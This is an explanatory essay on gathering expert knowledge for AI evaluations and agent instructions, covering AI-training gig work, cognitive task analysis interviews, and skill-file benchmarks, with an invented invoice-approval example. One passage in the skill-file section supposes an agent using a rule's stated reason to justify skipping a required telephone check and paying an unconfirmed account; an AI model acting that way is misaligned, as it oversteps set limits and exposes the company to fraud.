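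An advertised rate is also a poor guide to monthly earnings. Fowler (2026) describes in *I Work in Hollywood* how she signed up after another writer said that Mercor paid $150 an hour and called it easy money. She went through 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months.

### What the work is like

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine. One woman enjoyed her first project for Mercor, writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find requests that the model would fail, in the same amount of time.

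Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos, then invited them to do the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to at Mercor said that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. Software tracked their time to the second, and some turned it off and kept working unpaid because they feared losing the job if they missed a target. Mercor replied that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

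Some of the instability comes from how AI companies order data. A company finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch of data, and stops to see whether the data helped. It may then want something slightly different, or nothing more. Data companies therefore keep far more people waiting than they can employ at once.

Many of the workers were also training AI systems that might replace them. A documentary maker described the work as "being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." One television producer lost a recurring job when the show began using ChatGPT to draft episodes, and his first assignment from Mercor was to write a science fiction screenplay for an AI company.

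Dzieza's interviews can't show how common each complaint is, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. But several of the practices he describes would harm evaluations as well as workers. Managers often don't tell contractors who the client is or what the project is for, so a lawyer may write a rubric for a memo without knowing who will read it. Abrupt cancellations also make it harder to reach the people who wrote the criteria. When a new model makes a new kind of mistake, the company may have to find a different expert, who will have to guess what the first one meant.

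### How a bad hire shows

A poor hire is hard to spot because the company lacks the expertise to judge one. Mercor starts with a 20-minute video interview conducted by an AI, according to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors. Candidates can retake it up to three times and reuse the result for other roles. This makes it cheap to screen thousands of people, but an interview mainly tests whether someone can talk about a job, and retakes let them rehearse.

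The meaning of "expert" has also broadened. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer John Horgan quotes an unsolicited email inviting him to join Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and grade models on general reasoning. A good science writer may be excellent at that, but a company looking for professional experience would need to know which kind of expert it was getting.

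Credentials can hide a lack of recent practice. GDPval's published requirements set a minimum number of years in the occupation but don't specify how recent those years had to be. An expert who hasn't done the work recently is likely to write criteria that are correct but vague. In the invented invoice example, a finance manager who last handled invoices 15 years ago might write that the agent should verify supplier details in line with company controls. A working clerk would write that the agent should get someone to phone the number already on file, because a fraudulent invoice may carry the fraudster's number.

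Other contractors submit answers that a model wrote. Data companies forbid this because their clients are paying for human knowledge. Mercor says it has caught people doing it, according to *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a blog post that quotes press coverage. Deadlines add to the temptation. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her target time for each task fell from eight hours to five, then three and a half. She switched off the tracking software and asked chatbots how to write a request that chatbots would fail. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI, and had it make the text sound more human.

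Checking the style of an answer won't catch someone that careful, but the content may reveal more. A supposed expert whose criteria mostly restate the prompt, as the models' criteria did on the dietitians' tasks, is worth checking further, although a tired or hurried expert could write such criteria too.

AI help doesn't necessarily make an expert's finished work worse. Zeinali and colleagues found that experts using AI took about 23% less time than unaided experts. An agent running an open model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat the assisted work only about half as often as it did the unaided work. Another model judged the work, and its judgments may have been biased toward the polish that AI adds. Still, a team collecting reference answers from experts could reasonably allow AI if the experts declare it. The case for allowing AI is weaker when experts write criteria, because a company pays for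 those to learn what models leave out.

A short paid trial would probably reveal more about a candidate than a CV. The company could give candidates a realistic piece of work with a fault that only a practitioner would notice, then ask them on a call when they last dealt with something similar. An expert the company already trusts would have to plant the fault.

### Why experts can be hard to get

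Some fields have very few experts, which is a bigger problem for evaluations because they need several independent people. GDPval used one writer and at least three reviews per task, plus three graders per output, so a single task could occupy seven people if nobody did two jobs. That is a large share of a field with a few dozen practitioners. Higher pay helps only a little, because training more people takes years.

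The number of useful experts also shrinks as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he had been writing three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to finish one. He had to find questions the model couldn't answer, but it kept finding the right papers, even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The project soon ended.

More often, the experts exist but cost too much for the job. There are plenty of lawyers, but at $400 an hour and one hour per comparison, grading one model on GDPval's 1,980 comparisons would cost $792,000. Recruiting harder won't help much, but a company can use fewer hours or save the expensive experts for the decisions that need them.

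Confidentiality is harder to solve with money. An expert may be willing to help for an affordable fee but have no right to share a client's tax return or a patient's notes. Many big firms also won't share data because they don't like the idea of models that automate their business, according to Mercor's chief executive. The newsletter writer gadallon explains in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* that AI companies can instead hire former employees for what they remember.

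This approach assumes that know-how belongs to the worker and documents belong to the firm, a reasonable but blurry distinction. A former clerk from the invented manufacturer could surely explain that she phoned suppliers about new bank details, but she probably shouldn't reveal which suppliers the company pays late. Mercor's chief executive has acknowledged that contractors' work could compromise trade secrets, according to Slashdot.

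Another solution is to invent the documents. Mercor assembles teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants who role-play a company and produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks. One such company was a mining firm considering whether to enter the data-centre business. Other contractors then use the documents to test a model. This avoids leaking anyone's files, but a company that has existed for only a few days may lack the odd habits that real offices develop over years and that agents tend to miss.

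A business writing instructions for its own agent has an easier time because its clerks already have access to the real payment records. But it has to give them time to help build an agent that may take over their work, and a reason to do so.

### What one team did when experts ran short

A university project faced most of these difficulties on a small scale. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) studied three developers for 12 weeks in 2025 as they built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, modelled on the private consultations offered by the university's teaching centre. One of the researchers joined the team and observed it for 70.8 hours. Annalisa Szymanski also led the study of dietitians and mathematics teachers.

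The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but dropped the idea because recording needed consent, could change what people said, and might damage the trust that brought lecturers to the centre. Next they staged conversations with four volunteers, but these needed a lot of cleaning up and didn't resemble typed chat. They then built a program that simulated a lecturer asking for advice and paid 18 experts by the hour to reply to it, which produced more than 130 conversations.

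That was still too few to train the model, so the team modeled 1,000 synthetic conversations on the experts' ones. It had no time to check these directly and looked only at how the trained chatbot performed. Each substitute was easier to obtain than the last but less like a real consultation.

The evaluation went similarly. The developers drafted criteria from advice they found online, realised the criteria were generic, and held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, a total of nine expert-hours. The experts kept forgetting that they were there to judge the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording would affect the model judge's scores, and mostly made small edits.

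The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying every score proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating because they thought the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but they also adjusted the model judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own, so any of their misunderstandings could have affected the automatic scores.

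Even paid and interested experts got tired. One expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a time because the questions repeated, and so looked for more interesting ones. If experts choose this way, the dataset will contain too few routine cases. The same expert suggested replying by voice, which would feel more like a conversation.

Experts also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one, who half-joked that the simulator was trying to take the job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, since lecturers often came to them in confidence about personal difficulties. They were willing to help because they trusted the university, and said they would have felt less comfortable contributing to a commercial product. Szymanski and colleagues interviewed only people who had taken part, so the study doesn't show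 how many experts declined because of such worries.

They recommend that consent forms state whether an expert's contributions will train a model, test it or go into a finished product. They also suggest licences that limit reuse, regular expert reviews of synthetic data, and credit or a share of later rights. Such a consent form costs almost nothing and seems worth having on any project. Sharing rights would be much harder, because nobody can easily trace one consultant's tips through a thousand synthetic conversations.

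## Drawing out what experts do not say

Even a willing, well-paid and vetted expert leaves out much of what she knows. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They checked each lesson against a list of 46 steps they had drawn up with the help of three other surgeons.

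On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. The missing decisions probably matter most to anyone writing an agent's instructions, because an agent needs to know when to do something as well as how.

The same three surgeons then gave interviews based on cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview and observation methods for recovering the steps and decisions that experts leave out. They covered 44% of the list, or 20 steps, when they described the procedure without prompts. The interviewer's questions raised this to 66%, or 31 steps, which still left out a third of the procedure.

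We can't infer the percentages for accountancy or law from three surgeons and one short procedure. The list also came from surgeons, so it may omit steps that all of them took for granted. If it does, the real coverage was even lower.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a smaller comparison with a similar result. Four trauma surgeons described an emergency shunt procedure from memory, and five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments. A tenth, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis, and the resulting description was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, some of the difference may be due to the surgeon rather than the method. Still, giving surgeons visual aids and instruments evidently did not work as well as interviewing them.

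### Asking about real cases

Elicitation means getting experts' knowledge into words. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides its methods into studying the tasks experts usually do, interviewing them, and giving them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Researchers have described more than 100 kinds of cognitive task analysis alone, according to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*. A team writing an agent's instructions can work with a few.

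The simplest method is thinking aloud, in which the expert says what she is thinking while she does the task. This shows the order of the work, what she checks and where she hesitates. It misses what she does automatically, because she can only report thoughts she notices, and it misses any case that doesn't come up during the session. In the invented invoice example, suppose the clerk handles 20 invoices an hour and one in 500 has new bank details. The chance of seeing at least one of these in a two-hour session is about 8%.

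An interviewer can get around this by asking about the past. The best-established way is the critical decision method. Militello (2026) describes it in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, drawing on more than 30 years of using it and related methods. The interviewer asks the expert to recall a challenging incident, works out a timeline, and then goes back through it asking what she noticed, how she interpreted it and what she did. One incident can take up to two hours. Militello's colleagues have used the method with fighter pilots, nurses who care for premature babies, and women who were good at getting stains out of laundry.

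People remember their incidents fairly consistently. In one study that Militello cites, they gave the same account three and five months after the first interview, though a consistent account can still be wrong. In another study, nurses who hadn't taken part judged the findings accurate and useful. Those findings included expertise missing from the existing training materials.

The method's weakness is that people tend to remember dramatic incidents, while an agent will mostly do routine work. A version called the routine critical decision method asks about a recent ordinary case instead. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* used it to study how family doctors and specialists think about examining patients with indigestion. The routine version would also suit an accounts office, where few invoices are memorable.

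### How an interview finds the telephone call

In the invented example, an interviewer starts by asking the clerk how she approves an invoice. She says she matches it to the purchase order and pays if the difference is within 2%, which he could have learned from the manual.

He then asks for the last invoice that matched but she didn't pay straight away. She remembers one from a packaging supplier in March. He asks what she noticed first. "The bank details at the bottom had changed," she says, "so I rang them." He asks which number she rang, and she says it was the one in the supplier file.

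Next he asks what she would have done if nobody had answered. She would have left the invoice out of that day's payments, even if this meant paying late. Finally, he asks whether a new clerk would have known all this. "Probably not," she says. "I think I just picked it up."

The interviewer didn't need to know anything about payment fraud. He learned about the telephone call by asking for a case in which the clerk hadn't followed the written rule. His question about nobody answering was just as useful, because an agent would also need the second exception it produced, that it is better to pay late than to pay an unconfirmed account.

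### A method for beginners

Critical decision interviews take practice. Beginners struggle to get the expert to pick a useful incident, and often start probing before they have a clear timeline. Commoncog's *an easier method for extracting tacit knowledge* points out that needing this practice is fine for researchers whose clients pay for months of work on a training programme, but less so for someone who wants to capture a colleague's skills.

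Militello led a team that spent two and a half years developing an easier version for the US Navy, called applied cognitive task analysis. It has three kinds of interview, which a team can use together or separately:

- **Task diagram.** The expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which of them take difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less and tells the interviewer where to spend the remaining time.
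- **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for short examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly, improvising, using a trick of the trade or working around unreliable equipment. For each example, he asks what cues the expert used and why a beginner would find it hard.
- **Simulation interview.** The expert works through a made-up incident, which can be as simple as a page of text. She then names the main events and says how she read the situation at each one, which cues mattered and what a less experienced person might get wrong.

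In the invented example, the task diagram might lead the interviewer to the step where the clerk checks the supplier's details. The audit's question about anomalies would then have a good chance of bringing up the new bank account, even if the clerk couldn't think of a memorable incident. The audit gives less detail than a full critical decision interview because it collects many examples and spends little time on each.

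To test the method, Militello gave graduate students a six-hour workshop. Twelve of them then interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Experts in each field and psychologists judged that the students had drawn out relevant and accurate information about how the interviewees think. This shows that beginners can use the method, which is encouraging for companies that can't hire a psychologist, but not that it works better than an ordinary interview by a sensible person. Interviewers also still need to do background reading, and Militello says that preparing for an unfamiliar field can take several weeks.

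### Watching people and inventing cases

Observation reveals things that experts don't think to mention in interviews, including who else takes part. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* analysed vertebroplasty, a minimally invasive operation on the spine. The researchers watched ten operations in Germany, interviewed 13 surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists, and took the results to a panel of experts. They found six main steps, with 21 smaller steps for the surgeons, 20 for the nurses and 22 for the anaesthetists. Interviews with surgeons alone might well have missed much of what the nurses and anaesthetists did.

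An observer sees the clerk pick up the telephone but can't tell why. Observation, like thinking aloud, also works poorly for rare cases, but it takes almost none of the expert's time, so the observer can stay for days.

Interviewers can use contrived cases to ask about rare events, such as an invoice arriving with new bank details. These cases work best when whoever writes them has watched the job first. For *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, researchers used earlier observations of anaesthetists to write scenarios full of interruptions and overlapping tasks, then asked experts to talk through them. A writer who hasn't watched the job may vary the prices and quantities on 40 invoices and never think of changing the account number.

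Choosing cases carefully can save a lot of an expert's time. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2026) describes an interview with a radiologist about when a mammogram calls for a biopsy and when it suggests cancer. The researchers described each mammogram by 11 yes-or-no features, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, so asking both questions about each one would have taken 4,096 answers. They needed 36 or 38, depending on the order of the questions, and the interview took less than an hour.

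The method relies on monotonicity, the assumption that improving one feature of a case never makes the decision less favourable. If the expert rejects a case, she must therefore reject every case that is the same or worse on all features, and if she accepts a case, she must accept every case that is the same or better on all features.

The invented invoice agent shows how this works. Suppose that four things matter:

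1. the goods arrived
2. the price is within 2% of the order, or freight explains the excess
3. the supplier is on the approved list
4. the bank details are unchanged, or someone has confirmed them by telephone

Four yes-or-no checks on an invoice give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The interviewer first asks the clerk about an invoice that passes every check except the one on bank details, and she refuses to pay it. That answer settles half the cases, because she would also refuse the other seven combinations with unconfirmed bank details, each of which fails at least one more check.

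The saving depends on having the right features. The radiologist's rules matched the radiologist's own diagnosis in only 18 of 30 test cases. The other 12 needed features that weren't among the 11. In the invoice example, if nobody had put bank details on the list, the clerk could have answered every question correctly and the telephone call would never have come up. An interviewer should therefore use the open-ended methods first to identify the factors, and then use this one to find out how the expert combines them.

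The monotonicity assumption can also be wrong. If real deliveries always differ a little from the estimate, a clerk might trust an invoice less when it matches the estimate to the penny. Kovalerchuk and Fegley suggest rewording the features until the assumption holds, for instance by asking whether the amount is plausible instead of how closely it matches.

### Is elicitation really so hard?

Some practitioners thought that researchers exaggerated the difficulty of eliciting expertise. In the late 1980s, d'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* drew on some 2,000 sets of rules that his company and its customers had written, many for banks, insurers and manufacturers. He argued that elicitation can be fairly easy, rather hard or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise, and that narrow business tasks are often easy. He wrote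 that an expert who is comfortable and gets the right prompts "will exhaust any knowledge engineer".

His method was to put a rough program in front of the expert as soon as possible. The engineer drafts some rules, the expert corrects them, and they run the program on new cases. The program's mistakes remind the expert of rules she hadn't mentioned, which the engineer enters immediately before running it again. He says nearly everyone finds it easier to criticise a rule than to create one.

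One of his examples is a tacit exception much like the freight surcharge. The law reduced the formalities for handling a dead person's estate if it was worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would apply that limit exactly, but an expert at a bank would also allow the reduced formalities for an estate of £5,200, because the bank's safeguards covered it just as well. This exception isn't in any manual, but an expert who watches a program refuse the £5,200 estate will probably object at once.

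d'Agapeyeff disagreed with the researchers less than he seemed to. He called interviews without prompts or feedback a "dubious means" of getting rules out of experts, which fits the surgeons' 44%. He differed from them mainly in what he counted as success. A program that covers two-thirds of a task may be very useful to a loan officer who can spot its mistakes. It's a much worse result for an agent that works unattended.

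He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and his company sold the software. The work could also take a lot of expert time. In one experiment, 18 family doctors spent a weekend writing rules for diagnosing four common conditions, and the drafts they agreed on were "far from complete". If each doctor worked 16 hours, that comes to 288 hours, or 72 per condition. On another project, an engineer first heard about "blue widgets" in a chance remark near the end.

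His advice on choosing experts still applies. Managers tend to nominate someone from head office, who may be an excellent reviewer but may not know the tricks people use on the job. He also thought a project would probably fail if management had ordered the expert to take part. A company whose clerks suspect that the agent will replace them should take that warning seriously.

His method is easier now because an agent can follow plain written instructions, so nobody has to program the rules. A clerk can correct a sentence and see the effect on last month's invoices within hours. As with rubrics, it makes sense to interview her before she sees any of the agent's work.

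### Who should ask the questions

Two experts in the same field may interview each other poorly because they skip the same steps. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, recommend pairing the expert with someone who knows enough to follow the conversation but not enough to fill in the gaps unconsciously. This second person, a specialist in drawing out knowledge, should challenge leaps in the reasoning and occasionally change an assumption that the expert hasn't stated. In the invoice example, the specialist might ask what the clerk would do if the supplier had announced its new account by letter a month earlier.

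They tested this on themselves. One of them, an expert on detective and mystery fiction, worked alone to write 20 explanations of creative judgements. The pair then talked through the same topics for about three hours and edited the recordings into another 20. Three language models scored all 40 from 1 to 5, without being told how each was produced.

| Quality | Dialogue | Writing alone | Significant difference? |
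|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 | Yes |
| No missing steps | 2.91 | 2.63 | No |
| Unstated assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | No |
| Information for the length | 3.02 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Key claims tested with "what if" questions | 1.50 | 1.20 | No |

Dialogue's large advantage is almost guaranteed, since people hesitate when they talk and delete their hesitations when they write. It could matter to Zou and Xu, who want examples of reasoning to train models on. The row on unstated assumptions is the most relevant to writing an agent's instructions, and there dialogue had no measurable effect. One pair of people working on fiction can't settle the question, and Zou and Xu think training the questioner would help. But so far there's little reason to think conversation by itself recovers what an expert leaves out, and the surgeons'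 interviewer did better with structured prompts.

### How many experts, and how many hours

One expert isn't enough if she leaves out a third of the steps even with prompting. The question is how quickly the others fill the gaps. If each expert mentions any given step with probability *p*, and they forget independently of each other, then *k* experts together should mention this share of the steps:

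1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each expert mentions 66% of the steps, as the surgeons did on average, a second expert raises coverage to 88% and a third to 96%. These estimates are too optimistic because experts tend to forget the same things. Suppose instead that 60% of the steps are easy and 40% are hard, and that each expert mentions easy steps nine times in ten but hard steps only three times in ten. The average is still 66%, but extra experts help less.

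| Experts interviewed | Coverage if all steps are equally easy to forget | Coverage if some steps are much harder to recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | 96% | 86% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 93% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The split between easy and hard steps is made up, but the pattern should be typical. In the last column, the second expert adds about six steps to a 46-step list, the third adds three and the fifth adds one. Three experts therefore seem a reasonable number for most jobs. Going from three to ten is worthwhile mainly where a missing step could kill someone or lose a lot of money.

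*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* says that cognitive task analysis for such a tool typically involves more than 15 experts and should take three to six months. It also lets teams use saturation, the point at which further interviews produce nothing new, as a guide. Saturation is a sensible rule for common steps but less reliable for rare exceptions, since five clerks may not mention an exception that each has seen once.

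It helps to choose experts who see different parts of the work. In cardiac surgery, interviews with only nine people, a mix of surgeons, anaesthetists and perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine), produced a list of 137 cognitive processes. For invoices, a buyer and someone from the warehouse might add more than a third clerk would. Much larger samples serve a different purpose because they can show how common a practice is. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anesthesiologists work through simulated emergencies.

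The next table gives the estimated time needed for the hypothetical invoice agent, using three clerks. The lengths of the task diagram and the incident interviews come from Militello, and the other figures are guesses.

| Work | Clerks' hours | Interviewer's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Task diagram with one clerk | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two incidents with each clerk, at 2 hours each | 12 | 12 |
| Watching the office for two days | 0 | 16 |
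| Writing 40 contrived invoices and discussing them with each clerk for an hour | 3 | 11 |
| Turning the notes into draft rules | 0 | 24 |
| Checking the draft with each clerk for an hour | 3 | 3 |
| Total | About 18 | About 66 |

Eighteen hours is not much for a job that the agent may do thousands of times, and the interviewer's time could easily cost more than the clerks'. With lawyers or surgeons, the experts' time would be the larger expense, and the team would probably cut the incident interviews first and use the shorter knowledge audit.

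### Letting a model work out the steps

Experts may not need to explain themselves if a model can work out from examples what they do. Mina Cho and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, on mathematics tutoring for children in the first five years of school. They took 700 short conversations from an earlier project, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Experts had also written how they would have replied.

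The earlier project interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned the results into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step had a list of options, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. In one version it could write any number of steps, and in another it had to write exactly three. In a third, it received no conversations and had to rely on its training.

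They then tested each set of steps with GPT-4o and with novices. GPT-4o used the steps to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. The novices, who were recruited online and had no experience of tutoring mathematics, read the steps and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded. The table's last column shows how far the novices' scores fell below the experts', so lower is better.

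| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Number of novices | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps from GPT-4o's general knowledge | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Exactly three steps inferred from conversations | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Any number of steps inferred from conversations | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The model scored 0.246 points higher with the freely inferred steps than with the interview steps, and novices scored 0.517 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant. The model's result held up when Cho and colleagues repeated the whole process with two newer Claude models. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the interview steps did better, but that limitation matters little now.

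The scoring seems reasonable. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their overall ranking correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71. Agreement was good on caring (0.79) but weaker on usefulness (0.54).

The inferred steps beat the interview steps mainly on caring, and their lead in usefulness was not significant in either test. The second of the eight inferred steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try". In the interview steps, encouraging the pupil was just one option in a long list. Novices may have done better because they had a clear instruction to follow, in which case a good editor could have improved the interview steps too. The version with exactly three inferred steps did not significantly beat the interview steps in either test, which supports this suspicion.

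Cho and colleagues also tried general tips for tutors from two university websites. GPT-4o's overall score with these tips did not differ significantly from its score with the inferred steps. The tips scored well on caring, but the inferred steps scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness, so the model had extracted something specific to mathematics from the conversations.

The title's claim is therefore too broad. The study shows that a model can turn examples of expert work into clear guidance at least as good as one set of steps from interviews. It doesn't show that the model found anything the tutors couldn't have said. "Acknowledge the student's effort" is common advice, and none of the eight steps resembles the clerk's telephone call.

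### The need for recordings

Experts wrote the tutors' replies specifically for the earlier project. If each reply took two minutes, 320 of them would take nearly 11 hours, which is more than four two-hour interviews. Fewer replies might be enough, since the quality of the guidance levelled off as Cho and colleagues added conversations. However, the quality was unstable with only one to three conversations.

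Where records already exist, they could save experts a lot of time. Customer support teams keep their chats, and a model can read thousands of them without taking up the team's time. But a lot of expert work leaves a record only of the result. The invented company's payment records, for example, may not show the clerk's calls.

Rare cases are a problem here too. If one invoice in 500 has new bank details, a random sample of 320 has a 53% chance of containing none, and a model can't infer a rule from a case it never sees. The company could search its records for changed account numbers, but only if someone has already said that account numbers matter. A clerk can mention a case she has seen once in ten years, if somebody asks her the right question.

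## Writing the agent's instructions from expert knowledge

Once a clerk has described her exceptions, someone has to write them down where the agent will read them. Many teams now use a skill file, which is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it.

### What a skill file contains

A skill file begins with a name and a short description of the skill's purpose, followed by the instructions. The same folder can hold scripts and reference documents. The format is an open standard, so a company can write a file once and use it with agents from several suppliers.

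*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads the file in stages. At first the agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill. If a description seems to fit the task, it reads the full instructions, and it opens the scripts and references only when it needs them. A company can therefore install many skills without the agent having to read all of them for every job.

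The drawback is that an agent may never open the file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on tasks with suitable skill files installed. The share of attempts in which the agent opened a skill file ranged from 46% to 99% across the combinations. The file's description therefore deserves as much care as its instructions.

Most skill files are short. Li and colleagues downloaded about 767,000 public ones and found that the median file had about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or two to three pages of text. About 60% of the folders contained only the skill file.

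### The invoice rules as a skill file

The invented manufacturer's skill file might look like this:

```
name: approve-supplier-invoices
description: Use when deciding whether to pay a supplier's invoice
  against a purchase order. Not for expense claims or credit notes.

RULE
Pay an invoice if it matches the purchase order within 2%.

EXCEPTIONS
1. Pay an invoice that is over the limit if a carrier's freight
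   surcharge explains the excess.
   Reason: the carrier sets the surcharge after we place the order,
   so the order can't include it.
2. If the bank details have changed, hold the invoice until a clerk
   has phoned the supplier, even if every figure matches.
   Reason: a new account number can mean someone is
   impersonating the supplier.

The agent should stop and ask a clerk if the bank details have changed, the invoice is over the limit for any reason except freight, the warehouse has no record of the delivery, or the supplier isn't on the approved list. If nobody can confirm new bank details today, the agent should leave the invoice out of today's payments, because paying late is better than paying a thief.

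NEVER
- pay an account that nobody has confirmed by telephone
- use a telephone number from the invoice or from the message
  announcing the new account
- edit the supplier file
```

The whole file is less than a page long, and most of it came from the interview with the clerk.

The list of situations in which the agent should stop and ask can be long, because each question takes a few minutes of a clerk's time. The list of banned actions covers those that could lose the money for good. It should stay short, since every absolute ban will eventually block something sensible.

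### Why the file gives reasons

No author can foresee every invoice. Suppose one arrives for $10,380 against an order for $10,000, and the extra $380 is import duty that rose after the order. The file doesn't mention duty, so the agent has to stop and ask. If it knows the reason for the freight exception, it can also recommend paying, because someone other than the supplier set the duty after the order, as with freight. If the extra $380 were a "handling fee", the same reason would count against paying, since the supplier could have quoted the fee at the start.

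The reason for the telephone call matters more. A fraudster might first email to say that the supplier has a new telephone number, and a clerk updates the supplier file. Two weeks later, an invoice arrives with new bank details. An agent that follows the instruction literally asks a clerk to ring the number on file, the fraudster answers, and the payment goes through. If the instructions also explain that the call is meant to rule out impersonation, the agent has reason to notice that the number is only two weeks old and that nobody confirmed it.

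Giving reasons also carries a risk, because an agent can use them to justify breaking a rule. It might decide that an email is so obviously genuine that nobody needs to phone. The ban on paying unconfirmed accounts therefore has no exceptions. Experts also sometimes give wrong reasons, so it is worth asking a second clerk whether she would explain the rule the same way.

These arguments rest on an invented case. A company could test them with little effort by giving the agent two versions of the file, one with reasons and one without, and comparing its decisions on invoices that neither version covers.

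### How much skill files help

*SkillsBench* is the main test of whether skill files improve an agent's work. The current version, from June 2026, has 87 tasks in eight fields, including software, finance, natural science and office work. Contributors estimated that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task comes with curated skills, which are files that a contributor supplied and reviewers checked. A program determines whether the agent passes.

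Li and colleagues had each of the 18 combinations attempt every task three times with the curated skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 attempts. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agents had to find them. The skill files had to suit a whole class of tasks and couldn't contain the answer to any of them. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.

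Three of the combinations also tried the tasks with skill files that the same model had written for itself.

| Agent | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

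The first version of *SkillsBench*, from February, reported a much smaller loss. Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average, while curated skills raised it by 16.2. The models, some of the tasks, and the method have changed since then. In February, the agent wrote down the information that seemed necessary for the task and then did the task. In the current version, one session writes the skill files without doing the task, and a fresh session does the task with only those files to help.

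The new method seems to have caused its own problems. Li and colleagues examined 12 attempts by Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the second session never opened the files. An unopened file should not change the score, so this can't easily explain a loss of 11 points. In Claude Code, both sessions shared the same attempt, and writing the files sometimes used up the time for the task. The larger losses are therefore poor evidence about the quality of what the models wrote.

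Some of the self-written files were certainly bad, though. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated file included a warning against this assumption. But ten days after the experiment, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even this mistake was less clear-cut than it first appeared.

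### Who wrote the curated skills

These results don't quite prove that agents need experts, because *SkillsBench* doesn't establish that the people behind the curated skills had practised the professions concerned. Its 142 contributors, from universities and companies, submitted 400 candidate tasks, of which reviewers accepted 87. Contributors took the skills from public repositories or drew on their own earlier experience in the field. Reviewers screened the task instructions for AI-written text but not the skill files, so a model may have helped to write some of those files.

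The most useful files mostly contained published knowledge. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without the curated file, they made up their own statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The file named the method that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to run it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. In another task, the file explained how to find and read the reports that hedge funds submit to the US financial regulator, and the pass rate rose from zero to 68.5%.

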